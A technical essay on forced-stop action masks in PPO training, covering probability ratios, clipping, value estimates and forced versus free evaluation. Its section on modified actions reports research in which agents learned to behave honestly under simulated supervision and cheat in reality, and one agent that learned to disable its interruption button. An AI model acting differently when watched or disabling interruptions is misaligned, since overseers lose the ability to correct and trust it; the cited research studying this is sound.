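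Training methods for language models often explicitly exclude forced text from the loss. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a model picks a conversational strategy from a restricted set of labels and then writes a reply. The program evaluates old and new strategy probabilities over the same restricted set, and gives the formatting text it forces on the model zero weight in the policy's loss. Zero weight makes sense if the program will always supply the formatting, but a stop action that the agent must later choose on its own needs nonzero weight.

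SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, for example, lets an environment supply a mask through a single function, and Stappert and colleagues note that the Stable Baselines3 implementation builds on Huang and Ontañón's. Anyone who adds a forced-stop mask this way should expect PPO to compute its ratio from the masked probabilities. Training rewards would rise quickly, but the stop logits would get no gradient from the forced steps.

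### What clipping allows

Clipping has no effect with the masked ratio. With the unmasked ratio and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the stop rate takes about 34 batches to climb from 0.001 to 50%, as described earlier. It reaches only about 0.006 after ten batches, 0.04 after twenty and 0.24 after thirty. Forcing makes such a climb realistic because the agent no longer has to choose stop by luck in each batch.

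*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this slowness to fixed clipping limits. An action's probability can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times its old value, so rare actions can hardly move. In the paper's example, an action at 0.08 can gain only 0.016, although it has room to gain 0.92. With the same limit, a stop action at 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the limit protects very little in such cases. Raising an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far beyond any usual limit, but barely changes the distribution as a whole.

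The climb depends heavily on the clipping range and on the starting point:

| Start | Limit on the change per batch | Batches to reach about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $\epsilon = 0.1$, as in Yang and colleagues | 65 |
| 0.001 | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 34 |
| 0.001 | upper limit of 0.28, a variant that Li and colleagues compare | 25 |
| 0.001 | Li and colleagues' limit, at a setting of 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.000001 | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 72 |

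Li and colleagues replace the fixed range with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a stop action whose probability starts at 0.001, their formula gives successive limits of about 0.10, 0.28 and 0.50. They tested the method on language models solving mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether it keeps training stable with forced stops.

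These counts assume that every batch contains a forced stop in this state and that each update goes exactly to the limit. Real updates can overshoot the limit, especially when a batch contains many similar solution states.

A correct stop can also get a negative advantage, for instance when the value estimate is too high, or when rescaling puts an ordinary success below the batch average. With the unmasked ratio, the update then lowers the stop rate until it reaches 80% of its old value. The problem is worse if updates from other records have already raised the stop rate. Suppose $q_{\text{old}}$ was 0.000001, other updates have raised $q$ to 0.01, and $A$ is −0.1. The ratio is then 10,000, and PPO's minimum keeps the full term of −1,000 in the objective. If the advantage were positive, the same minimum would cap the term at 1.2$A$. This asymmetry may be why Wu and colleagues needed their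 extra cap on the ratio.

The mixed ratio starts at 0.001, already far outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so one might expect clipping to switch it off. For a positive advantage it doesn't. With $A = 1$, PPO takes the smaller of the unclipped and clipped terms:

$$\min(0.001,\ 0.8) = 0.001$$

The unclipped term wins, and its gradient survives. With $A = -1$ the result is

$$\min(-0.001,\ -0.8) = -0.8$$

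which is a constant, so the gradient is zero. In the words of *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, clipping removes the incentive to move "farther beyond the clipping boundary" in the direction that the advantage favours. A ratio of 0.001 lies below the range, a positive advantage pulls it back towards the range, and only a negative one would take it further out.

With the mixed ratio, a forced stop can therefore raise the stop rate but not lower it as long as that rate is below 0.8. The upper limit of 1.2 never applies, because $q$ can't exceed 1.

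Learning is slower with the mixed ratio. For small steps of plain gradient ascent on this state's logits, with a constant advantage and the old policy refreshed at every step, raising the probability of stopping from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 130 times as many steps with the mixed ratio as with the unmasked ratio before clipping. Half of the mixed ratio's steps only raise it from 0.001 to 0.002. Adam, the optimiser that Huang and Ontañón used, rescales gradients by their recent size and could narrow the gap. It probably wouldn't close it, because the same weights also receive much larger gradients from ordinary steps.

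### What the entropy bonus adds

The effect of the entropy bonus at a forced step depends on which probabilities the program uses to compute it. Yang and colleagues use only the probabilities of the allowed actions, as do Müller and Sabatelli. A forced stop leaves one allowed action, so the entropy and its gradient are zero whatever the policy's weights are. The masked ratio is also constant, so the forced step adds nothing to the policy update.

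If the program uses the unmasked probabilities instead, the bonus does act. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give its contribution to the logit of an action with probability $\pi$ as $-\beta\pi(\log \pi + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ the weight of the bonus. When the 999 building actions share the remaining probability equally, the push on the stop logit works out as

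$$-\beta\, q(1-q)\,\ln\frac{999\,q}{1-q}$$

The entropy bonus's gradient for the stop action is zero when the stop probability is at its uniform value of 0.001, positive below that value and negative above it. If training combines a masked ratio with an unmasked entropy bonus, the update at a forced step therefore only pushes the stop probability towards 0.001.

Under the unmasked ratio, the entropy bonus is negligible at first. At a stop rate of 0.5 and a typical $\beta$ of 0.01, it amounts to −0.017, against a push of 0.5$A$ from the reward. But $A$ shrinks as the value network comes to expect the reward. If $A$ settled at 0.05, the two would cancel at a stop rate of about 0.66, or about 0.13 under the mixed ratio, where the reward's push is weaker by a further factor of $q$. The entropy bonus can therefore hold the stop rate well below 1 later in training.

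### How stop can lose probability in solution states

The stop rate in solution states will probably change even if the forced steps don't directly raise or lower it, because the network uses the same weights in every state.

Zabounidis and colleagues studied this kind of spillover for invalid actions in training without masks. Their motivating example is a "descend" action that works only at a staircase. Until the agent finds a staircase, every attempt to descend fails, and each failure lowers the action's logit. Because the weights are shared across states, the logit also falls at staircases the agent hasn't reached yet.

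Their theorem makes this precise for a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features. The logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ describes the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for that action. In a deep network, $\phi(s)$ corresponds to the last hidden layer. The theorem has two conditions:

1. In every visited state, action $a$ is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
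2. The features of the unvisited state $s^*$, where $a$ is valid, overlap on balance with the features of the visited states.

The proof has three steps. On average, a policy gradient step changes an action's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. By the first condition the advantage is negative in every visited state, so the step subtracts from $w_a$ a weighted average of the visited features. By the second condition, this subtraction lowers the logit at $s^*$ as well, by some amount $\kappa$. Finally, the logit changes of all $n$ actions add up to zero, so the denominator of the softmax can't fall below its starting level and offset the loss. If the policy starts out uniform and $K_T$ is the sum of the $\kappa$ values over $T$ steps, then

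$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

The paper describes the decline as exponential, which is true in $K_T$ but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each push is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the pushes weaken as the action becomes rarer. In the simplest case, with exact average gradients and identical features, the probability would fall roughly as $1/T$.

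The measured drops in probability are still large. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 1/43 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a corridor task with 11 actions, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 1/11 to below 0.001. When invalid actions were masked during training, both actions kept probabilities between about 0.5 and 1 in states where they were valid.

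An entropy bonus keeps the declining probability above a lower bound, but the bound is weak. The paper gives it as $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a reward of 1, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it equals $e^{-10{,}000}$, though the actual probability may be far higher.

The same argument plausibly applies to the stop action, though nobody seems to have proved or measured this. Stopping in an unfinished state is legal, but it earns nothing or a penalty. Once continuing to build has some chance of success, stopping is the worse choice, which effectively satisfies the first condition. The second condition is likely to hold too, because solution states often look almost the same as unfinished ones, sometimes differing by a single cell. The theorem also requires that the agent has not visited $s^*$, and the agent does visit solution states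 when stop is forced. But with the masked ratio and a masked entropy bonus, those visits contribute nothing to the stop weights, so the proof can treat those states as unvisited.

Forcing can even make the update lower the probability of stopping more strongly. If a wrong stop carries no penalty, the advantage of stopping in an unfinished state is zero minus the value of that state, and rewards from forced stops raise that value. Before any rewards arrive, the advantage is about zero, so the update barely lowers the probability of stopping there and has little effect on it in other states.

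Some numbers show how the three ratios compare. Suppose an episode passes through 20 unfinished states and then a forced stop, every state has a value of 0.5, and the stop rate is 0.001 throughout. On average, each unfinished state pushes the stop logit down by 0.0005, which adds up to 0.01 per episode. The forced stop has an advantage of 0.5 and pushes the logit up as follows:

| Ratio | Upward push from the forced stop | Downward push if features overlap completely | Net effect in the solution state |
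|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0 | 0.01 | stop becomes rarer |
| Mixed | 0.0005 | 0.01 | stop becomes rarer |
| Unmasked | 0.5 | 0.01 | stop becomes more likely |

Complete overlap would mean the network can't distinguish the states at all. But with the mixed ratio, an overlap of just over 5% is enough to make the net push downward at this stage. With the masked ratio, any positive overlap is enough.

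Spillover may help explain why many forced actions in lilGym had very low probabilities. The agents were penalized for stopping on unfinished images, and could easily have learned to avoid stopping on similar-looking finished ones too. If Wu and colleagues did use the unmasked ratio, the forced stops were pushing the policy toward stopping throughout training.

Spillover also makes the agent stop too early, because a strong push towards stopping in solution states raises the stop rate in unfinished states that resemble them. These errors partly correct themselves, since the mask doesn't constrain the agent in unfinished states. When the agent stops in one, it gets no reward, and the update lowers the probability of stopping there. To act correctly in both kinds of state, the network needs features that distinguish them, but masks may do little to encourage such features. When Zabounidis and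 colleagues masked invalid actions throughout training, the network's internal activations for states where an action was valid and states where it was not stayed correlated at about 0.8 or more. They responded by training the network to predict validity as a separate task.

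## How forced stops change value estimates and the states seen

If every visit to a solution state ends in a forced stop, the return from there is always 1, so the value network's estimate rises towards 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* defines the value function as the expected return under the policy that generated the data. With forcing, that policy is the network's policy plus the mask that forces the stop. Without the mask, a policy with a stop rate of 0.001 and little chance of succeeding later would have an expected return of about 0.001 from the same state, so the estimate, though correct for the masked policy, is about a thousand times too high for the unmasked one.

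### Credit for building, but less and less for stopping

The high estimate is useful, because it gives credit to the building actions that lead to a solution. Take the last building action before a solution state, and suppose the estimated value just before it is 0.1. Let $v$ be the estimate in the solution state, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The two advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{build}} = (0.99v - 0.1) + 0.99 \times 0.95\,(1 - v), \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{stop}} = 1 - v$$

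| Estimated value in the solution state | Advantage of the last building action | Advantage of the forced stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The building action keeps its credit throughout, at first from the reward one step later and afterwards from the value estimate. The forced stop loses 95% of its credit over the same period, even if the network is no more likely to choose stop than before.

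In unfinished states, the higher value estimates make the advantage of stopping more negative. If 40% of attempts from an unfinished state reach a solution, stopping there has an advantage of about −0.4 with forcing and −0.0004 without it. This lowers the probability of stopping in unfinished states and, to some extent, in solution states that look similar.

The balance between the two pushes can therefore reverse during training. Suppose the value estimates have reached 0.8 in unfinished states and 0.95 in solution states, and the policy stops with probability 0.01 everywhere. Twenty unfinished states then push the stop logit down by about 0.16 in total, while the forced stop, with the unmasked ratio, pushes it up by 0.05. If more than about 31% of the downward push carries over to the solution state, the stop action becomes less likely there, although the same ratio gave a strong net upward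 push early in training.

### A race between two networks

Whether the policy learns to stop before the signal fades depends on how fast each network learns. If the value estimate closes a tenth of its remaining gap to 1 with every batch, it passes 0.95 after 29 batches. By then, the stop rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 20% if every policy update with the unmasked ratio still reached the clipping limit of 1.2.

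That is optimistic, since a smaller advantage usually means a smaller update. If the first update reaches the clipping limit and later ones shrink in proportion to the advantage, the stop rate levels off at about 0.6%, because the advantages add up to only 10 however long training lasts. In this simplified case, the stop rate would pass 50% only if the value estimate closed at most about 2% of its gap per batch.

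A more accurate value network can make the problem worse. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* describes giving the value network information that the policy doesn't get, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. In its experiments on language models, this made the value predictions more accurate and sped up learning. In a task with forced stops, a value network given the target would probably recognise solution states quickly, so the advantage of stopping would disappear sooner.

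A smaller problem is that an ordinary value network can predict values outside the possible range of returns. If it estimates 1.05 in a solution state, a correct stop with a reward of 1 has an advantage of −0.05. The same paper fixes this by passing the network's output through a function that keeps it strictly between the lowest and highest possible reward, so a forced stop with a reward of 1 always has a positive advantage, though possibly a tiny one.

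Forcing the stop only some of the time slows the inflation. If the program forces it on one visit in ten, the stop rate is 0.001 and missed stops lead nowhere, the value is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.1009$$

and a stop keeps an advantage of about 0.90. The value then rises as the policy itself learns to stop. At a stop rate of 50% it is 0.55, which still leaves an advantage of 0.45.

Methods without a value network have a similar problem. Some use the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task as the baseline. *HPO* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 or 1, a success then has a positive advantage only if another attempt in the group failed. If forcing brings the success rate to 95% and each group has eight independent attempts, all eight succeed in 66% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

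### What normalisation does to a small advantage

Normalisation, which rescales advantages by the batch average and standard deviation, can completely undo the fading. In the earlier example, where only one of 2,048 steps has a nonzero advantage, the forced stop's normalised advantage is still about 45 after its raw advantage has shrunk from 1 to 0.05. The result depends on the batch, and in a minibatch of 64 it would be about 8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that averages and standard deviations from small minibatches are noisy.

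Real batches also contain other advantages. If these have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, normalization changes a forced stop's advantage from 1 to 5, or from 0.05 to 0.25. If the batch average is 0.1 instead, the advantage of 0.05 becomes −0.25, which counts against a correct stop. Averages above zero are likely while the agent is improving, because the value estimates lag behind the returns.

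*Best Practice Critic Optimization* recommends dropping this normalisation, partly because of such sign changes. The other reason is that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its best, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. This second reason is weaker for forced stops, because their advantages shrink even when the unmasked policy is still bad at stopping. In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that a language model could already solve, removing normalisation gave about the same training reward and better results on other problems.

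*Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for language models, found that leaving out the division made training more stable when nearly all rewards were alike. For a forced stop, this would remove the amplification but not the sign problem (0.05 minus 0.1 is still negative). *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) instead scales the positive and negative advantages separately, so that both groups have the same average size and no advantage changes sign. This looks better suited to forced stops, although the method was designed for robot control and the paper doesn't test it on them.

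### What happens after a missed stop

If the stop action is forced throughout training, the agent never takes a building action in a solution state. Without the mask that forces stopping, an agent with a stop rate of 10% takes a building action on 90% of its visits to solution states, and it has no training examples of what follows.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) explains that the usual guarantees for learning action values require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A rule that always blocks an action in some state breaks this requirement, so the agent may settle on an inferior policy. A rule that depends on the agent's earlier moves can still let it try every action in every state. In Chen's example on a four-by-four grid, an agent that is forbidden to move right twice in a row can still try moving right from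 any given cell, provided its previous move was not to the right. But if it may move right only after two moves up, it can never do so from the bottom two rows. A forced-stop mask depends only on the current state, so it blocks the same actions on every visit.

How unfamiliar the next state is depends on the task. Suppose the agent colours cells on a grid and, instead of stopping, paints one cell of a finished grid the wrong colour. It has probably seen many grids with one wrong cell, because they come just before solutions, and it may know how to repair them. Repairing the cell returns it to the solution state, where it has another chance to stop. Over five visits to that state, a 50% chance of stopping on each visit gives a 97% chance of stopping at least once, and a 10% chance gives 41%. Alternating between damage and repair might also explain some of the loops that Wu and colleagues saw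 in lilGym.

In other tasks, the agent can't undo a mistake. If it adds a surplus part to a finished object and has no action for removing it, it can no longer earn the reward. It may have produced such objects early in training by adding the surplus part before the last correct one. As it learns to build the object directly, this mistake becomes rare, and later batches contain few examples of it.

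The missing experience also affects the value network. The network extrapolates the values of states that follow a missed stop from states that look similar, some of which are solution states with values near 1. This does no harm while the mask stays on, because the agent never continues past a solution state. If training continued without the mask, the first advantage estimates would depend on these extrapolated values.

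### When a better reward is a few steps away

So far, every solution has earned a reward of 1. Suppose instead that stopping immediately earns 0.2, but three more building actions would lead to a state where stopping earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth $0.99^3$, or about 0.97. A mask that forces a stop at the first positive reward gives the agent 0.2 every time. The value estimate settles at 0.2, and the agent never collects data showing that the state could have been worth almost five times as much.

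The agent might still find the larger reward by a route that avoids every state with a smaller reward. If all routes pass through such states, as they might when a design improves gradually, the agent can't find the larger reward under this mask, no matter how long training lasts.

Forcing leaves the best achievable return unchanged if, in every state $s$ where the mask applies,

$$r_{\text{stop}}(s) \ \ge\ \max_{a \ne \text{stop}} Q^*(s,a)$$

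where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible without the mask. The reward for stopping must be at least as large as the best discounted return from carrying on. If this holds, some best policy already stops in all of those states, so the mask takes nothing away from it. But any policy that reaches solutions equally well scores the same with the mask on, even if it would never choose stop there. The condition keeps a best policy available; it doesn't make training select it.

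When every solution gives a reward of 1 and building gives none, the condition always holds. If rewards range between 0 and 1, the program can meet the condition by forcing the stop only when the reward is at least 0.99, because any alternative takes at least one more step. This threshold is safe, but forcing can then help in fewer states. In the example, stopping for 0.2 would be the best choice only if the full reward were at least 161 steps away.

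A bad threshold can be hard to notice early in training. An agent that completes the three extra steps only one time in ten would earn about 0.10 on average by continuing, so stopping for 0.2 is better for it. Continuing would be better if it succeeded more than 21% of the time, but the mask prevents it from getting the practice it needs to reach that rate.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proves a version for people who know action values only approximately. If every estimate is within $\beta$ of the true optimal value, the program can remove each action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate. This never removes an optimal action, and the remaining actions are at most $4\beta$ worse than optimal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the estimate for stopping in the example would be at most 0.3 and the best estimate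 for continuing would be at least 0.87, so the rule would remove the stop action and keep the building action that leads to the larger reward.

### Learning when the program changes the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general framework for cases like this. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the ordinary decision process: $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For a forced-stop mask, it is

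$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a solution state and } a \text{ is stop} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a solution state and } a \text{ is not stop} \\ \pi(a \mid s) & \text{in all other states} \end{cases}$$

Algorithms that agree in an ordinary decision process can learn different policies here. Langlois and Everitt compare four:

- *Q-learning* assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step. It ignores the modification and learns the policy that would be best without it.
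- *Virtual Sarsa* uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, and in the long run also ignores the modification.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the agent really carried out. It takes account of modifications at later steps but ignores the one at the current step.
- *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They adapt to the modification completely.

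In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and can complete it honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw for one extra point. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which carries a 3-point penalty. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to cheat, so the supervisor kept aborting them. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the abort and cheated in the simulation instead. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality. Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 runs.

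The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, which permanent forcing prevents. A Q-learning agent could still learn to stop. Its estimate for stop in a solution state would approach 1, while the untried building actions would keep their starting values or whatever values the network inferred from similar states. As long as those stayed below 1, the agent would choose stop even after the mask was removed. PPO can't rely on this comparison between actions, because its policy learns from the difference between the reward and the value estimate, and that difference shrinks to zero.

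Langlois and Everitt don't analyse PPO. They did test REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, on a choice between three actions where the program favoured whichever ones the policy considered unlikely. It behaved differently from all four other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. The equations for PPO suggest that the answer depends on the probability ratio:

| Algorithm | Counts on forced stops later in the episode | Learns to stop from a forced stop |
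|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes, if untried actions don't look better |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |
| PPO, masked ratio | yes | no |
| PPO, mixed ratio | yes | weakly, until the advantage fades |
| PPO, unmasked ratio | yes | strongly, until the advantage fades |

PPO with the masked ratio resembles an evolution strategy, since it improves the return of the policy with the mask on. PPO is closer to empirical Sarsa when it uses the unmasked ratio. In all three versions, the value network predicts returns as if the program will keep forcing stops.

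*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides some experimental support for this. In one task, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless it first presses a button that disables interruptions. A2C, a policy gradient method with a value network like PPO's, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as learning a policy that would be optimal if no further interruptions happened. A forced-stop agent has to meet the same standard when it is tested without the mask.

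### Which action to record

When a program overrides the agent, its designer also has to choose which action to store. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared the options for safety systems that replace dangerous actions. Storing the replacement as if the agent had chosen it lowered performance, most clearly with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own policy. Forcing a stop and using the unmasked ratio creates the same mismatch.

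Storing the action that the agent originally chose avoids the mismatch. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a trading simulation that caps the size of the agent's trades, so PPO uses the probability of the original, uncapped action. With a forced stop, however, this method would credit the reward to a random building action. Every choice in a solution state would earn the same reward of 1, so the updates would cancel out on average and the policy would learn nothing about stopping.

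Krasowski and colleagues got their best results by storing the agent's original action and subtracting a penalty whenever the program replaced it. With 1,000 actions, learning to stop this way would be very slow at first, because the agent would have to choose stop by chance to find out that it avoids the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 and a stop rate of 0.001, the average gradient on the stop logit would be only about 0.0001 per visit.

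Penalties change what the agent aims for. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves, for the kind of safety system it studies, that if every intervention carries a penalty, the best policy avoids interventions altogether. Without a penalty, a forced stop gives a reward of 1, so the agent learns to seek it out.

Forcing the stop action can lead the agent to prefer the wrong solutions. Suppose one way of building reaches a solution in 60% of attempts, but the network often fails to recognise these solutions and stops in only 10% of them. Another way reaches a solution in 50% of attempts, and the network stops in 90% of those. With forcing, the first gets an average reward of 0.6 and the second 0.5, so training favours the first. Without forcing, if the agent gets only one chance to stop per attempt, the first gets 0.06 and the second 0.45.

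## What tests with and without the mask measure

In that last example, the first way of building scores 60% with the mask on and 6% with it off. A *forced test* evaluates an agent with the forced-stop mask on. A *free test* runs the policy without the mask, so the agent has to choose stop itself. A paper could report either figure as the success rate, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

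### Two success rates from one policy

Let $p$ be the reach rate and $q$ the stop rate, as before. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent that fails to stop in a solution state gets back to one before the episode ends. A forced test ends in success at the first solution state, so its success rate is simply $p$. In a free test, the agent stops on its first visit with probability $q$, on a second visit with probability $(1-q)rq$, and so on:

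$$S_{\text{forced}} = p, \qquad S_{\text{free}} = p\left(q + (1-q)rq + (1-q)^2r^2q + \dots\right) = p \cdot \frac{q}{1-(1-q)r}$$

The formula assumes that $q$ and $r$ stay the same from visit to visit, which is only roughly true for a real agent. The reach rate is the same in both tests because the mask changes nothing until the agent first enters a solution state.

Suppose an agent has a reach rate of 0.9 and gets back to a solution state half the time after a missed stop.

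| Stop rate | Success once the agent has arrived | Forced test | Free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the forced stop, the policy and the reward check together succeed 90% of the time, but the agent may not have the check when people use it. Anyone who saw only the forced score would conclude that the agent has nearly solved the task without the check.

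This agent finds a solution in nine episodes out of ten, but its free score of 0.002, seen alone, could suggest that PPO can't find solutions. A free test of 100 episodes would record no success about 84% of the time. Improving exploration would barely help, since raising the reach rate from 0.9 to 1 would lift the free score from 0.0018 to 0.0020, whereas raising the stop rate to 0.5 would lift it to 0.60. Training may never have affected the stop decision, because forced stops give the stop logit no gradient under the masked ratio. In that case, the low score reflects how the program computes the ratio more than the difficulty of the task.

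The free score also depends on how easily the agent can recover after missing a stop. With a stop rate of 0.05, the score is 0.045 if a missed stop permanently ruins the work, and 0.46 if the agent gets back to a solution state 95% of the time. Two papers could therefore report scores that differ tenfold for agents that find and recognise solutions equally well.

A single test without the mask is enough to get both scores. If the program runs the reward check without forcing a stop and logs the first solution state in each episode, the share of episodes with a logged state is the score with the mask.

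### When the mask belongs in the test

Testing with the mask is fair if the reward check will be available when the agent is in use, and if every method in the comparison gets the same check. An agent that builds formal proofs can call a proof checker after every step, so it doesn't need to guess when the proof is complete. The same is true of an agent that repairs software against a complete set of unit tests. Testing without the mask would lower these agents' scores for not knowing when to stop, which doesn't matter when they can run the check.

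Giving the check to only one method can badly distort a comparison, because the check helps even an agent that has learned nothing. The untrained 1,000-action agent would succeed about 1,000 times as often in a forced test as in a free one. A forced test should therefore include an untrained agent as a baseline, to show how much of the score comes from luck and the check.

If the unit tests accept unfinished work as complete, the mask forces the policy to stop too early. For example, if the tests wrongly accept 1% of unfinished states and an episode passes through 50 of them, the mask would force a wrong stop in about 39% of episodes. To measure this, the evaluation should use the unit tests for the mask and a stricter standard, such as human review, for the score. It should also count how often each method runs the unit tests, because evaluation with the mask can run them once per step,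 while a competing method that submits one answer per episode runs them once.

A forced test doesn't measure performance fairly when its check relies on information the agent won't have, such as the hidden answer to an ARC puzzle or the true box around an object in a photograph. LilGym's hand-written checks have the same problem, because a new sentence wouldn't come with one. The forced score is still useful for diagnosis in these cases, as long as the paper labels it clearly and doesn't compare it with free scores from other work.

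### Who should end the episode

Researchers who train robots and simulated agents to navigate have argued over the same choice. In some early work, the simulator ended the episode and recorded a success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations, advises against this because the agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". It recommends giving every agent an action called DONE. The evaluation uses the agent's position when it takes this action, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode". An agent that never chooses DONE fails, even if it came close to the goal.

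They justify the rule by saying that the agent must understand that it has arrived, but "understand" overstates what the rule tests. If every goal were about 20 steps away, an agent could do well by choosing DONE after 20 steps without recognising anything. The rule does ensure that the agent itself decided to stop, which isn't the case when the simulator ends the episode.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend a score that takes the length of the route into account, called SPL, for success weighted by path length:

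$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(d_i, \ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $d_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. Forcing the stop would raise this score by turning missed stops into successes and by cutting off any wandering after the first arrival. Suppose an agent in a free test walks 10 metres straight to the goal, makes a 10-metre loop and then stops correctly. It scores 0.5, whereas a forced test would stop it before the loop and give it a score of 1.

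Two years later, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, kept the rule for the task of finding an object such as a chair. An agent succeeds only if it chooses to stop at a place it can physically occupy, within about a metre of the object and with the object in view. An evaluation may assume that an oracle turns the camera towards the object, but the agent gets no such help with stopping. The help with the camera fits the fairness criterion well, because the oracle stands in for a separate module that could really take over once the robot is close enough.

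*Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds two practical objections to letting the simulator stop the agent. An agent that relies on the simulator's signal will, without it, keep exploring after reaching the goal. If the signal is also present in training, the agent sometimes learns to explore efficiently while ignoring which goal it was given. A test in which the simulator stops the agent can't detect this, because an agent that explores the whole room eventually passes the goal anyway. Repeating the test with the wrong target in the agent's input could detect it. If the agent still reaches the real goal about as often, it isn't using the target.

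Success rates can depend heavily on whether the agent has to end the episode itself. In *Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) report that their best agent had a success rate of 41.1% when the simulator recognised success, and 17.3% when the agent had to end the episode.

A test without the mask measures the stop decision only if a wrong stop lowers the agent's score. ARCLE allows unlimited submissions by default, so an agent could submit after every edit and collect the reward at the first correct grid. It would need twice as many steps, but it would otherwise do as well as in a test with the mask, even if it couldn't recognise a solution. Ending the episode at the first submission, as Anderson and colleagues require, prevents this.

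### Working out perfect stopping afterwards

A benchmark can keep the free test as its main measure and still show how much bad stopping reduces success. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that direct a simulated household robot. Its 870 tasks include cleaning whichever dishes are dirty. The model issues one command at a time and sees only images of the result. It succeeds if it calls stop and every condition of the task holds in the final state.

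During each episode, the program records which conditions hold after each step. Wei and colleagues then count the failed episodes in which all conditions held at some point but the model didn't stop. These episodes would have succeeded if the model had stopped at the first such step. They can calculate this offline because a stop ends the episode. Other kinds of help require new runs because they can change what the model does next. For example, the models acted differently when they were told after each action whether it had worked.

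Perfect stopping would have added between 9.0 and 11.7 percentage points to the success rates of the ten models tested. Adding that gain to a model's actual success rate, its free score, gives roughly its score in a forced test. The table estimates forced scores this way for five of the models, in the easier of the benchmark's two modes. Its last column divides the free score by the forced one.

| Model | Free score (%) | Gain from perfect stopping | Approximate forced score (%) | Share of arrivals that became successes |
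|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 11.7 | 53.8 | 78% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 27.7 | 9.2 | 36.9 | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 64% |
| RynnBrain11-9B | 3.7 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 24% |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 21% |

The gains look similar in percentage points, but GPT-6 Astra turned more than three quarters of its arrivals into successes, while Molmo2-ER-4B turned only about a fifth. The best model did 16 times as well as the weakest when each chose its own stops, but would have done only about four times as well if both had stopped perfectly. A ranking by forced scores would therefore hide much of the difference between these models.

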